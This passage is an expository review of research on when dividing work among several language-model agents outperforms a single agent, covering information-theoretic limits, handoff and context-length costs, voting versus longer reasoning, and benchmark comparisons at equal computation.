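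For example, suppose a yes-or-no answer depends on one fact in the context. If the single agent overlooks the fact 30 per cent of the time and guesses, it is wrong in 15 per cent of cases. If the note omits the fact 10 per cent of the time, an agent that reads the note perfectly is wrong in 5 per cent. If the two rates were swapped, the single agent would be wrong less often. The theorem allows both outcomes, so Tran and Kiela predicted that the single agent's lead would shrink as its context degraded, and tested this by deliberately corrupting contexts.

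The argument also doesn't account for the work of reasoning. A ledger's final balance follows from its opening balance and its entries, so the context leaves no uncertainty about *Y* before the model starts to think. By this measure, neither a chain of thought nor a note with a finished calculation adds anything, yet both are very useful to a model that can do only a limited amount of computation per token. Tran and Kiela present their result as one about a fixed thinking budget, but no budget appears in the derivation. The proof therefore shows that messages between agents can't create information, but not whether dividing the work helps a model make better use of limited computation.

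### Networks of agents with no new evidence

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general result. They model a multi-agent system as a loop-free network of stages. All the stages may share some evidence, such as a prompt and a set of documents, and each may also receive its own, such as a tool's output. The stages send messages to one another, and the last one acts. No such network can do better on average than a central decision maker that has all the same evidence and always chooses the best action.

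To see why, let *H* be the central decision maker's evidence. Given *H*, each possible action has some expected loss. However complicated the network's messages are, the network ends up choosing each action with some probability, so its expected loss given *H* is a weighted average of those losses. That average can't be lower than the smallest of them, which the central decision maker gets by choosing that action.

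In this model, when a planner, a worker and a critic all read the same prompt, the only design question left is how to compress the evidence they share. A database query or a test run can improve the decision because it adds new evidence. But a single agent that ran the same query or test would benefit too, so the value of tools is not in itself a reason to use several agents.

Ao and colleagues also calculate the size of the loss. Under log loss, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, a message *M* costs

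*I*(*Y*;*H*|*M*)

which is the information about *Y* that someone with *M* would still gain from seeing *H*. The cost depends heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose that reading a legal file puts the probability of a breach of contract at 90 per cent for half of all files and 50 per cent for the rest, and that the summary is "breach likely" for every one. Someone who reads only the summary should estimate 70 per cent. The summary then costs about 0.10 nats per file under log loss (a fair coin toss has 0.69 nats of uncertainty). Under the Brier score, the squared error of the stated probability, it costs 0.04. If we count only wrong verdicts, it costs nothing, because readers of the files and readers of the summaries can both answer "breach" every time and be wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

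The lost information matters again when a human can review difficult cases. Ao and colleagues prove that the best policy is to refer a case whenever the expected loss from deciding automatically exceeds the expected loss from review. Suppose a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.2. A system with the full files will decide the 90 per cent cases and refer the others, for an average loss of 0.15. With only the summaries, the estimated chance of error is 30 per cent in every case, so the system refers them all, for an average loss of 0.2.

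Accurate reports can still omit the information needed to answer a question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) studies agents that each have private evidence and report only their own probability for the answer. It gives a case in which perfectly accurate reports lose log 2 nats, the information in one fair coin toss. Two coins can produce such a loss. If each agent sees one toss and reports the probability that the tosses match, each correctly reports 50 per cent and the decision maker learns nothing, although the two tosses together would settle the question. The paper proposes checking which facts reach the final model, and comparing its predictions with those of the same model given all the private evidence. If the final model has every fact it needs and still does badly, missing evidence can't fully explain the failure.

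As Anchan and Sen point out, the central decision maker in the theorem has unlimited capacity. It reads any amount of evidence without error and finds the best action no matter how much calculation that takes. Like Tran and Kiela's theorem, this one gives an upper bound on the performance of multi-agent systems, which a real single agent may not reach either.

### When several agents win by trying again

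Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, prove the result mentioned earlier, that the advantage of several agents over one grows with the number of steps. A task has *d* steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability σ. A single agent has to get all of them right, so it succeeds with probability

σ^*d*

In the multi-agent system, *N* agents attempt every step, and if any of them is right, an aggregator picks that answer with probability *r*. The chance that all *N* fail at a step is (1 − σ)^*N*, so the system succeeds with probability

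[*r*(1 − (1 − σ)^*N*)]^*d*

(The definition printed in the paper puts *r* outside the power, but Anchan and Sen note that the proofs use this version.)

If σ = 0.95 and *d* = 20, the single agent succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. With *N* = 3 and *r* = 0.99, all three agents fail at one step in 8,000, so the system gets each step right with probability 0.98988 and the whole task with probability 0.82.

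The proof compares the two systems one step at a time. Here the multi-agent system is 0.98988/0.95 = 1.042 times as likely to get a step right, so over *d* steps its advantage is 1.042^*d*, which grows without limit. It is 2.3 times as likely to succeed at 20 steps and about 61 times at 100. But this ratio keeps growing even as both systems' chances of success approach zero. At 1,000 steps the multi-agent system succeeds about four times in 100,000.

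Tang and colleagues also consider a task's width, the number of different skills each step requires. As width increases, σ falls towards zero and the relative gain levels off at (*rN*)^*d* − 1, so they conclude that depth matters more than width. In this example, however, the gain levels off at about 2.9 billion, so the limit has little practical meaning.

The improvement in this example comes from extra attempts. The multi-agent system makes 60 attempts at steps where the single agent makes 20, and the comparison doesn't account for the other 40. With *N* = 1, the formula gives 0.29, which is worse than the single agent because the aggregator occasionally makes a mistake. A single agent that attempts each step three times and uses the same aggregator also reaches 0.82.

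A fairer comparison would let the single agent do the whole task three times and use the aggregator once at the end. It would then succeed with probability 0.73. The remaining nine percentage points come from choosing an answer after every step, which a single agent can also do. Choosing at each step limits the damage from a mistake, much as Hora's subassemblies limit the work lost to a phone call.

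The extra attempts also have to fail independently. Tang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that each agent generates its final answer separately. But the agents in their experiments are copies of one model, and they all receive the same debate as input. If half of each agent's 5 per cent error rate comes from steps that every copy gets wrong, the multi-agent system's success rate drops from 0.82 to 0.49.

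Tang and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model 900 arithmetic problems and 2,500 writing tasks, and compared one chain of thought with a debate among several agents. The benefit of debate grew more with depth than with width. On the writing tasks, the two systems' quality scores stayed within about 5 per cent of each other, and the single agent lost mainly by leaving out required keywords. Because the debate used several times as many model calls, these results can't separate the effect of discussion from that of repeated attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that multi-agent systems beat a single model allowed repeated samples in only 24 per cent of 360 comparisons.

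### When short attempts can't replace a long one

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks for which more attempts are a very poor substitute for longer reasoning. The model receives a list of connections between numbered points, such as (29 54) and (15 2), in random order. Given a starting point and two targets, it has to decide which target connects to the start. The points form two separate networks of the same shape, so the model can only find out by following the connections.

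Their first theorem concerns transformers, the standard type of language model, with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. One chain of thought can solve the problem if its length can grow as a fixed power of the number of points in the network, which leaves room for a systematic search. If each chain instead has a fixed maximum length, a majority vote among many chains does barely better than guessing on large networks, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the network's size.

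The proof treats the whole voting system as one circuit. A chain of fixed length passes through a fixed number of layers a fixed number of times, so a circuit of fixed depth can do the same computation. Counting the votes adds only a few more layers. The theorem relies on an assumption from complexity theory that circuits of this kind can't solve every problem a computer can solve with very little (logarithmic) memory. If the assumption holds, tracing connections is one of the problems they can't solve.

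That result covers only chains whose length stays fixed as the network grows. For longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each reasoning step looks up the neighbours of one point. On a network of two separate paths of length 100, 99 look-ups are always enough. With 49 or fewer, the model has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being right, because the stretches it has explored are too short to join up and the random numbering of the points gives no clue about the rest. Voting among these short chains doesn't help, because it can only amplify an existing tendency to be right.

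The exponential result in the paper's title comes from a "bridge graph", a row of junctions with two routes between each pair of neighbours, one twice as long as the other. The model can only explore outwards from the start, and at a junction it can't tell which route is short. A run with a tight limit on look-ups therefore has to guess well repeatedly, and its chance of doing so falls exponentially with the number of junctions. With 1,000 junctions and short routes of 10 steps, the theorem guarantees near-certain success with 24,000 look-ups. With 12,000, which is still more than the shortest path needs, the advantage over guessing is at most about one in ten trillion. Making up for a chain half as long would therefore take an enormous number of extra chains.

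To test this, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with added dead ends. Some learned from examples of the shortest path, others from examples of a full search that tried a route, hit a dead end and went back. On five-junction graphs, the model trained on full searches always found a valid route, and the one trained on shortest paths never did. Across graph sizes, the shortest-path model was as accurate as random guessing at each junction, which succeeds once in 768 attempts at five junctions and would succeed once in 786,432 at ten. A third model, trained on paths with some detours, found a valid route 21 per cent of the time on three-junction graphs. After four rounds of further training on its own correct answers, it reached 92 per cent, and its chains of thought had become longer.

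Three existing 32-billion-parameter models followed the same pattern on a small bridge graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach, and voting helped only beyond that point. Mirtaheri and colleagues think the best mix of length and repetition depends on the problem, and that adding repetitions helps more than adding length once the chains are long enough. They acknowledge that no proof yet connects their look-up model to real transformers.

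These results are often relevant to the choice between one agent and several, but they concern redundant short chains, which all start from the beginning and share nothing except a vote. Agents that hand off work in sequence could easily solve the two-path problem. Each agent would follow ten connections and pass on the last two points it reached, so the next agent would know where to continue and which way the previous one had come. The bridge graph would need a longer note listing the routes already tried. The theorems therefore show that some problems require many steps in sequence, but not that all the steps must stay in one context.

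### Reasoning as a series of smaller choices

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) analyses the implicit decomposition in a chain of thought. It treats answering a question as choosing one of *A* possible answers. The model can choose directly or make a series of smaller choices that narrow the answer down, like following the branches of a tree.

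Their argument depends on how the error rate grows with the number of options *m*. With a fixed amount of training data, more options mean fewer examples of each, so the nearest useful example is farther away. The options also lie closer together, so the model must switch between answers more sharply. Each effect multiplies the error by about *m*^(1/*k*), where *k* is the number of dimensions in which the inputs actually vary. Together they make the error proportional to *m*^(2/*k*).

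If the model makes *n* choices with *m* options each, it can reach *m*^*n* = *A* answers. The chance of a mistake somewhere is at most the sum of the chances at each step, or *n* × *m*^(2/*k*) in the same units. For 10,000 possible answers and *k* = 4, this gives:

| Number of steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
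| 10 | 2.5 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 25.2 |

The first few steps greatly reduce the error because they replace one very hard choice with several easy ones. After about five steps the choices are already easy, and each further step mostly adds another chance of error. In general, the best number of options per step is *e*^(*k*/2) and the best number of steps is (2/*k*) ln *A*. The error is lowest when every step has the same number of options. On a question with four possible answers, splitting the choice into two steps raises the relative error from 2 to 2.8.

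The evidence for the error law is reasonably good where similar inputs usually have the same answer. When Nadgir and colleagues sorted images into different numbers of meaningful groups, a vision model's error rose roughly as predicted. When they grouped the image categories at random, the number of groups made little difference. They also found that the language model Qwen3-32B's uncertainty about the next token was about ten times lower in a worked mathematics solution than in ordinary text, which fits the idea that each step involves only a few plausible options.

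The evidence for a best length in real models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues prompted two 2024 models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3, to reason at different lengths on mathematics problems. Error was usually lowest at an intermediate length, but the hardest competition problems showed no clear optimum, and Nadgir and colleagues say the experiments don't prove that a best length exists. The formula is also built from upper limits on error, so it shows that reasoning in steps beats answering directly only if the error of a direct answer is assumed to be close to its limit.

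This account supports using small steps but not separate agents, because the whole chain stays in context. It also treats any wrong choice as final, whereas the models that Mirtaheri and colleagues trained on full searches succeeded because they could backtrack.

The two theories lead to opposite conclusions about the two-path problem. It has only two possible answers, so with *k* = 4 the formula puts the best number of steps at about a third, which in practice means answering at once. In the look-up model, however, answering at once is no better than tossing a coin. Nadgir and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of possible answers and assume that small changes to the input rarely change the answer. But in a shuffled list of connections, changing two entries can reverse the answer. The best number of steps therefore depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence, as well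 as on the number of possible answers.

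## Predicting the task length at which splitting starts to pay

Anchan and Sen express the attention tax and the handoff tax in the same unit, so a designer who measures both can calculate how long a task must be before splitting it is worthwhile. The theorems about lost information don't determine which tax is larger.

### Two taxes in one unit

Let ε(*c*) be the probability that a step fails when the agent has *c* tokens in its context. The log-loss of that step is

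*g*(*c*) = −log(1 − ε(*c*))

When a failure rate is small, the log-loss is almost equal to it, so a 1 per cent failure rate means a log-loss of about 0.01 nats. If steps fail independently and the task needs every one of them, their log-losses add, and an agent with a total log-loss of *G* succeeds with probability *e*^(−*G*).

Suppose that the task statement takes *c*₀ tokens, each step adds *k* more, and a handoff note takes *s*. At step *t* a single agent has *c*₀ + *kt* tokens in its context, while a fresh agent that has just received a note has only *c*₀ + *s* + *k*. The attention tax at step *t* is the difference in their log-loss:

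*a_t* = *g*(*c*₀ + *kt*) − *g*(*c*₀ + *s* + *k*)

The handoff tax *h* is the log-loss added by starting from a note instead of the full history, after correcting for the history's greater length. Without that correction, a note could look better than the history it summarises because it is shorter.

The simplest error curve is a straight line, on which each extra token adds λ to the log-loss of a step. If every agent takes one step, splitting a task of *L* steps avoids the attention tax on every step after the first and incurs *L* − 1 handoff taxes. The net gain is

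(*L* − 1)(λ*kL*/2 − λ*s* − *h*)

The gain is positive once the second bracket is, so the shortest task on which splitting wins has a length of

*L** = ⌊2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*)⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. (The minimum is two, since a one-step task can't be split.)

For a ledger, Anchan and Sen assume *k* = 400, *s* = 300, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and *h* = 0.02, which they chose as plausible values and did not measure. The single agent fails about 1 per cent of steps at the start, 5 per cent by the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent by the hundredth. The formula gives 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of one-step agents does better from 22 onwards.

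But one-step agents are a poor design here, because a handoff adds as much log-loss as ten transactions' worth of extra context. An agent that takes *m* steps spreads one handoff tax over all of them, which comes to *h*/*m* per step. Its context also grows along the way, which adds about λ*km*/2 per step. On a long task, the sum of these is smallest when

*m** = √(2*h*/(λ*k*))

In the example this is √20, or about 4.5, so each agent should handle four or five transactions. The same assumptions give these chances of completing 100 transactions without an error:

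| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 24 | 16.1% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

With a better chunk size, splitting also becomes the better choice on shorter tasks. When each agent handles five steps, splitting already does better than not splitting on a ledger of eight transactions, so the figure of 22 applies only to agents that hand over after every step.

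### When one agent never loses

If the error rate doesn't depend on context length, λ is zero and a fresh agent has no advantage. Each handoff then adds some loss or none, so a single agent does at least as well at every task length and chunk size. Tran and Kiela reached the same conclusion using information theory.

Many real curves probably rise and then level off. Splitting then wins if the total attention tax that a fresh agent avoids over its run exceeds one handoff tax. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, the curve levels off 0.163 nats above a fresh agent's first step, and a handoff adds 0.204, so one-step agents never win. A two-step agent avoids 0.163 nats on its first step and about 0.147 on its second, for one handoff, and splitting wins on every task of 28 steps or more. A small loss of accuracy can therefore justify splitting if it affects enough steps.

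The same reasoning applies to the length of the note. A longer note omits less but takes up more of the next agent's context. With one-step agents and a straight-line curve, the best length is where one more token would reduce the handoff tax by exactly λ.

### Repeated attempts against longer thinking

Anchan and Sen analyse redundancy separately. They compare a majority vote among *N* attempts, each with the same thinking budget, with one attempt that has *N* times that budget. Longer thinking lowers the error rate only to some floor. Voting also has a floor, because it can't correct questions on which most attempts fail. When *N* is large enough, the method with the lower floor has the lower error rate.

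In the simplest version, all the attempts share a single outcome with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. If each attempt fails with probability ε, voting can't reduce the error rate below ρε. Suppose that one attempt fails 16.1 per cent of the time and that unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8 per cent. With ρ at 0.2, voting can reduce the error rate to 3.2 per cent, so it is the better choice. With ρ at 0.8, voting can't get below 12.9 per cent, so longer thinking is better. The two are equal when ρ is about 0.5.

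Real failures may overlap in other ways, and the correlation between pairs of attempts doesn't fully determine the floor. For a step with a 5.5 per cent failure rate and a correlation of 0.12, the floor is 0.7 per cent in the simple version but could be as high as 3.1 per cent under other patterns with the same correlation. Anchan and Sen did not measure the floor for longer thinking in any model, so this part of the theory is untested.

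### The ledger test

To test the first part of the model, Anchan and Sen used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, on the ledger task described earlier. They first measured the error curve from 17,000 steps by single agents. The failure rate rose from 2.7 per cent with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71 per cent with more than 36,000.

They measured the handoff tax on a separate set of 100 ledgers. An agent processed twelve transactions, and then the next five were run twice, once in the same conversation and once by a fresh agent with a note. The continuing agents failed on 5.2 per cent of steps and the fresh ones on only 2.0 per cent. But the continuing agents had about 6,200 tokens in context on average, against 1,600 for the fresh ones. Correcting for this gives a handoff tax of 0.036 nats, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.18. (These figures leave out fees, which inherit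 any error in the balance.)

From these measurements, Anchan and Sen calculated that a chain of five-step agents should become the better system at ten transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. They then compared the two systems on the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. In the table, "all steps right" again excludes fees and also requires each note to carry the balance forward correctly.

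| Transactions | System | All steps right, predicted | All steps right, observed | Final balance right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Single agent | 46% | 50% | 49% |
| 20 | Chain | 61% | 69% | 64% |
| 50 | Single agent | 1% | 6% | 4% |
| 50 | Chain | 27% | 24% | 18% |
| 100 | Single agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | Chain | 7% | 11% | 10% |

The chain did better at all three lengths, and no prediction was off by more than nine percentage points. This is good evidence for the model, because the predictions used no results from the chain. However, Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs had finished and they had tried a different analysis.

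They also didn't test the crossover. All three lengths are above ten transactions, so a theory that splitting always helps would have predicted the same winner each time. A run at five or eight transactions, where the single agent should do at least as well, would have been more informative. They didn't vary the chunk size either. Their measurements put the best size at about 4.8 steps, close to the five they used, but the uncertainty in the handoff tax alone means it could be anywhere from one step to about eleven.

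The single agent wrote longer answers as its context filled, and 5.1 per cent of its calls hit the 512-token limit, compared with 0.13 per cent of the chain's. Excluding every ledger on which either system hit the limit leaves 12 ledgers at 100 transactions, of which the chain got one right and the single agent none. At 20 transactions the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, with almost all of the extra in its notes, but at 100 the totals were about equal.

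### What counts as a failure

Anchan and Sen found a very different curve in an earlier pilot with the same model. They gave the model 100 arithmetic word problems of six operations each, and put irrelevant prose in front of them to vary the context from about 100 to 63,000 tokens. The share of wrong answers rose only from 5.5 per cent in the shortest context to 6.0 per cent in the longest.

The context began with an instruction to end the response with the answer on a line of a particular form. The model never omitted this line in the shortest context, but omitted it 25.5 per cent of the time in the longest. Of those 51 responses, 47 still gave the correct number, but a program that looked for the answer line would have counted all 51 as failures.

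The same thousand responses therefore support both a flat curve and a steep one. A designer would have a strong reason to split the task at these lengths if their software needs the answer line, but no reason if they care only about the arithmetic. Repeating the instruction next to the question may be an easier solution than adding agents. Anchan and Sen expect this would flatten the steep curve, although they didn't try it.

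The ledger curve is probably steeper than the arithmetic one because each ledger step depends on earlier material, whereas the prose in the pilot could be ignored. The ledger curve also includes the effect of a single agent's past mistakes, which stay in its context and can lead to new ones.

### Three kinds of noise

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, developed a similar account for long documents, which several workers can read in parallel. Each worker reads one chunk and reports to a manager, which produces the answer. They divide the resulting errors into three kinds:

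- Task noise is what the answer loses because even perfect reports on separate chunks would leave something out.
- Aggregator noise is what the manager loses when it combines perfect reports badly.
- Model noise is the loss from the workers' own mistakes, which become more common as chunks get longer.

Each kind of noise is a ratio between two scores, and multiplying the ratios gives the whole system's score relative to a perfect one. If the system retains 90, 95 and 80 per cent at the three stages, it scores about 68 per cent of what a perfect system would. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as in the ledger model. Anchan and Sen treat task noise as the counterpart of their handoff tax, and model noise as the counterpart of their error curve.

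Together AI's *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a summary of the research for a general audience, shows how changing the workers' instructions can prevent some of these errors. The task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose the two smallest are 3 and 7, in different chunks. Workers asked for the second-smallest number in their own chunk will report neither. If each worker returns its two smallest numbers instead, the manager can identify 7 as the answer. In the experiments, a separate planner model rewrote the workers' instructions in this way.

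Xu and colleagues tested six tasks on inputs of 128,000 tokens, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Chunk size made little difference for looking up the value stored under a key. Splitting helped with finding a number of a given rank, answering questions and summarising, and smaller models that read in chunks often beat GPT-4o reading the whole text. Splitting hurt performance on identifying a character whose name had been masked in a script, because the clues were spread across many scenes. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens had mixed and mostly small effects.

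A designer can find a good chunk size by trying several sizes on a few documents. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of questions, an exhaustive search found that 16,000 tokens was best, with a score of 0.63. Testing each size on five documents led to the same choice. Testing on three led to 2,000 tokens, which scored 0.55.

Xu and colleagues also prove that splitting must outperform a single model on long enough inputs if the single model's log-loss grows faster than linearly with length and each chunk adds at most a fixed amount of loss. These premises already contain most of the conclusion, and the first can't hold indefinitely on every task. On a question with four options, a model that ignores the text still gets a quarter of the answers right, so its average score stops falling. The proof is therefore more useful for lengths at which accuracy is dropping quickly. For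 the 2024 models in these experiments, that drop began in the tens of thousands of tokens.

### How steep the curve is for current models

Newer models may have flatter curves, which would favour integrated reasoning. If λ in the ledger example were ten times smaller, the crossover for one-step agents would move from 22 transactions to 202, and the best chunk size from about 4.5 to 14. But if the handoff tax also became ten times smaller, neither number would change, because both depend on the ratio of *h* to λ. Better models therefore favour integration only if they improve faster at using long contexts than at using notes.

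Retrieval from long contexts has improved quickly. In one common test, a model must find a particular one of eight similar items in a long conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 36.6 per cent on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September, gives 73.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3 per cent for the new model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent at half that length, so its accuracy on this kind of task falls only slightly as the text gets longer.

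Scores still decline as the input gets longer on tasks that require a model to follow connections or keep track of changes. Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card on GraphWalks, a test in which the prompt lists the links in a large network. Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million when it had to explore outwards from a starting point. It scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to find the points that linked directly to a given one.

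*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison, with 30 models and inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It distinguishes between recall, state tracking (applying a long series of changes) and pattern learning (inferring a tendency from many examples). Recall stayed fairly constant as inputs grew, but on the other two, some models lost up to 80 per cent of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were often no better than a naive strategy at following balls under swapped cups, counting coins in piles or tracking orders in a market.

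These state-tracking tasks look ideal for splitting because the positions of a few balls fit in one line, which a chain of agents could pass on with almost no handoff tax. Yen and colleagues didn't test a chain, however, and their curves reflect other limits besides the attention tax. They told the models not to use code, and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens at every input length. Longer inputs therefore left fewer reasoning tokens for each swap, whereas the ledger experiment allowed the same number for every transaction. One Qwen model ran out of tokens while working through the swaps one by one. Raising the allowance to 32,000 tokens helped little, but even that may be too few to trace every swap in a 128,000-token text.

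Question difficulty can matter as much as text length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens and made the questions harder. Several of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on the easier versions, but every model's performance collapsed as difficulty increased. A curve measured on easy questions may therefore badly underestimate the attention tax on hard ones.

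Some models lose accuracy long before their context is full. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and that they made least use of evidence in the middle of the text. Training for longer contexts can also reduce a model's general performance. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), long-context versions of the small open models Phi-3 and OLMo 3 did significantly worse than the short-context versions in 20 of 23 comparisons. If larger models have the same problem, splitting a task has a further advantage, because a developer could run the short pieces on the more accurate short-context version.

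*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to divide documents among several agents, and compared this system with GPT-5.4 on questions that require combining many items from one text. The Qwen system did worse on short documents but caught up once they exceeded 40,000 tokens. Because the two systems used different models, this result can't show at what length splitting would start to help GPT-5.4.

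### How much current models lose at a handoff

Strong models also seem to lose little accuracy from handoffs on some tasks. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol summarise their work and restart whenever the context passed a set limit. Across six sets of long tasks and 22 combinations of task and limit, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.7 percentage points to a gain of 5.6. For each model, accuracy fell by more than two points in at most five of the 22 combinations.

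In the most extreme version, the model summarised and restarted after every action, which corresponds to a chunk size of one:

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Restart after every action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% |

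SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in software projects, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. In both, the agent's changes to files persist after a restart and the next call can look at them, so the note needs to contain much less than a ledger note does. Most of the tasks were also fairly short. Even with the full history, the median run on SWE-bench never had more than 32,000 tokens in context for Opus 4.5 or 18,000 for Sol, so there was little attention tax to avoid.

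*EdgeBench* (2026) suggests the opposite for longer work. It ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks for up to twelve hours, with a context limit of either 200,000 tokens or a million. Both versions could save files and progress notes. The version with the larger limit scored higher at every checkpoint, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. On these tasks, the benefit of keeping more of the history outweighed the harm from a longer context. A plausible reason is that the benchmark measures how well agents learn from experience, and experience is hard to condense into a note.

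Belcak and colleagues accept that summaries must sometimes fail. For example, an agent that records a growing series of coin tosses in a note of fixed length will eventually lose some of the results. They suggest storing the full history outside the context, where the agent can search it. OpenAI introduced a similar feature in Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes from one context to the next and can search its earlier contexts for anything the notes omit. This should lower the handoff tax without filling the new context, if the agent realises something is missing and knows what to search for.

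## Experiments that compare one agent with several at equal computation

Several agents nearly always use more computation than one, so a team's higher score may come only from the extra computation. Five agents debating a question for three rounds make 15 model calls, and in later rounds each agent also reads what the other four wrote. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, a debate like this used 19,571 tokens per question, enough for about 22 separate attempts by one agent.

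Comparing a team with a single attempt can be misleading, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's re-analysis of results from Choi and colleagues shows. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a majority vote on five agents' initial answers 74.7 per cent, and a debate among those agents 71.5 per cent. The extra attempts raised accuracy and the discussion then lowered it, but a comparison with only the single attempt would make debate appear to add 4.5 points. In the wider audit of nine studies, teams beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, and 53 of those leads disappeared when the single model could also make repeated attempts.

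### Equal limits on thinking

Tran and Kiela tested one agent and five team designs on factual questions that take several steps to answer. The questions came from two sets, FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. They used four models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The limit on thinking ranged from 100 to 10,000 tokens per question, and each team had to share it among its members. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

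| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

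The single agent had the best average at every limit of 500 tokens or more. Most of the teams beat it at 100 tokens, but no system could produce a useful chain of thought that short.

At 10,000 tokens, debate, ensemble and parallel roles were all within a point of the single agent. In each of these designs, at least two agents attempt the whole question. The sequential and subtask-parallel designs, which divide the question, were still 3.9 and 2.7 points behind. This suggests that dividing the question did more harm than using several agents.

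The debate and ensemble systems that nearly matched the single agent also used many more thinking tokens, which was possible because the limit was only a maximum. On MuSiQue with Qwen and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the single agent used 1,462 on average and got 27.1 per cent right. The debate used 4,465 tokens for 24.4 per cent, and the ensemble used 6,230 for 24.5 per cent. The comparison with the sequential team is fairer at a limit of 1,000, where both systems used slightly more than 900 tokens. The single agent scored 26.0 per cent and the team 22.9 per cent.

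Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, was an exception to these averages. On MuSiQue, it did better with debate than as a plain single agent at every token limit. At 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0 per cent with debate and 41.9 per cent as a plain single agent. With added instructions to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, the single agent reached 45.5 per cent. Much of debate's advantage here may therefore have come from getting Gemini to think for longer.

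The prompts contained the question but no supporting documents, so even the single agent worked with a short context. The teams therefore had almost nothing to gain from dividing the context, and we can't infer from these results whether a single agent or a team would do better on a 100,000-token legal file.

### Too little exploration, or too much

Tran and Kiela also compared the errors of the single agent and the sequential team. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent answered 124 of 1,175 questions correctly, only the team answered 72 correctly, and both answered 265 correctly. Choosing the correct answer whenever either system gave one would score 39 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the single agent, so the two systems have partly different weaknesses.

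On the 72 questions that only the team got right, the team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. The correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning on 42 per cent of these questions and in the single agent's on 12.5 per cent. On the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team tended to drift from the question. In 23 of those cases, it wrote the correct answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one.

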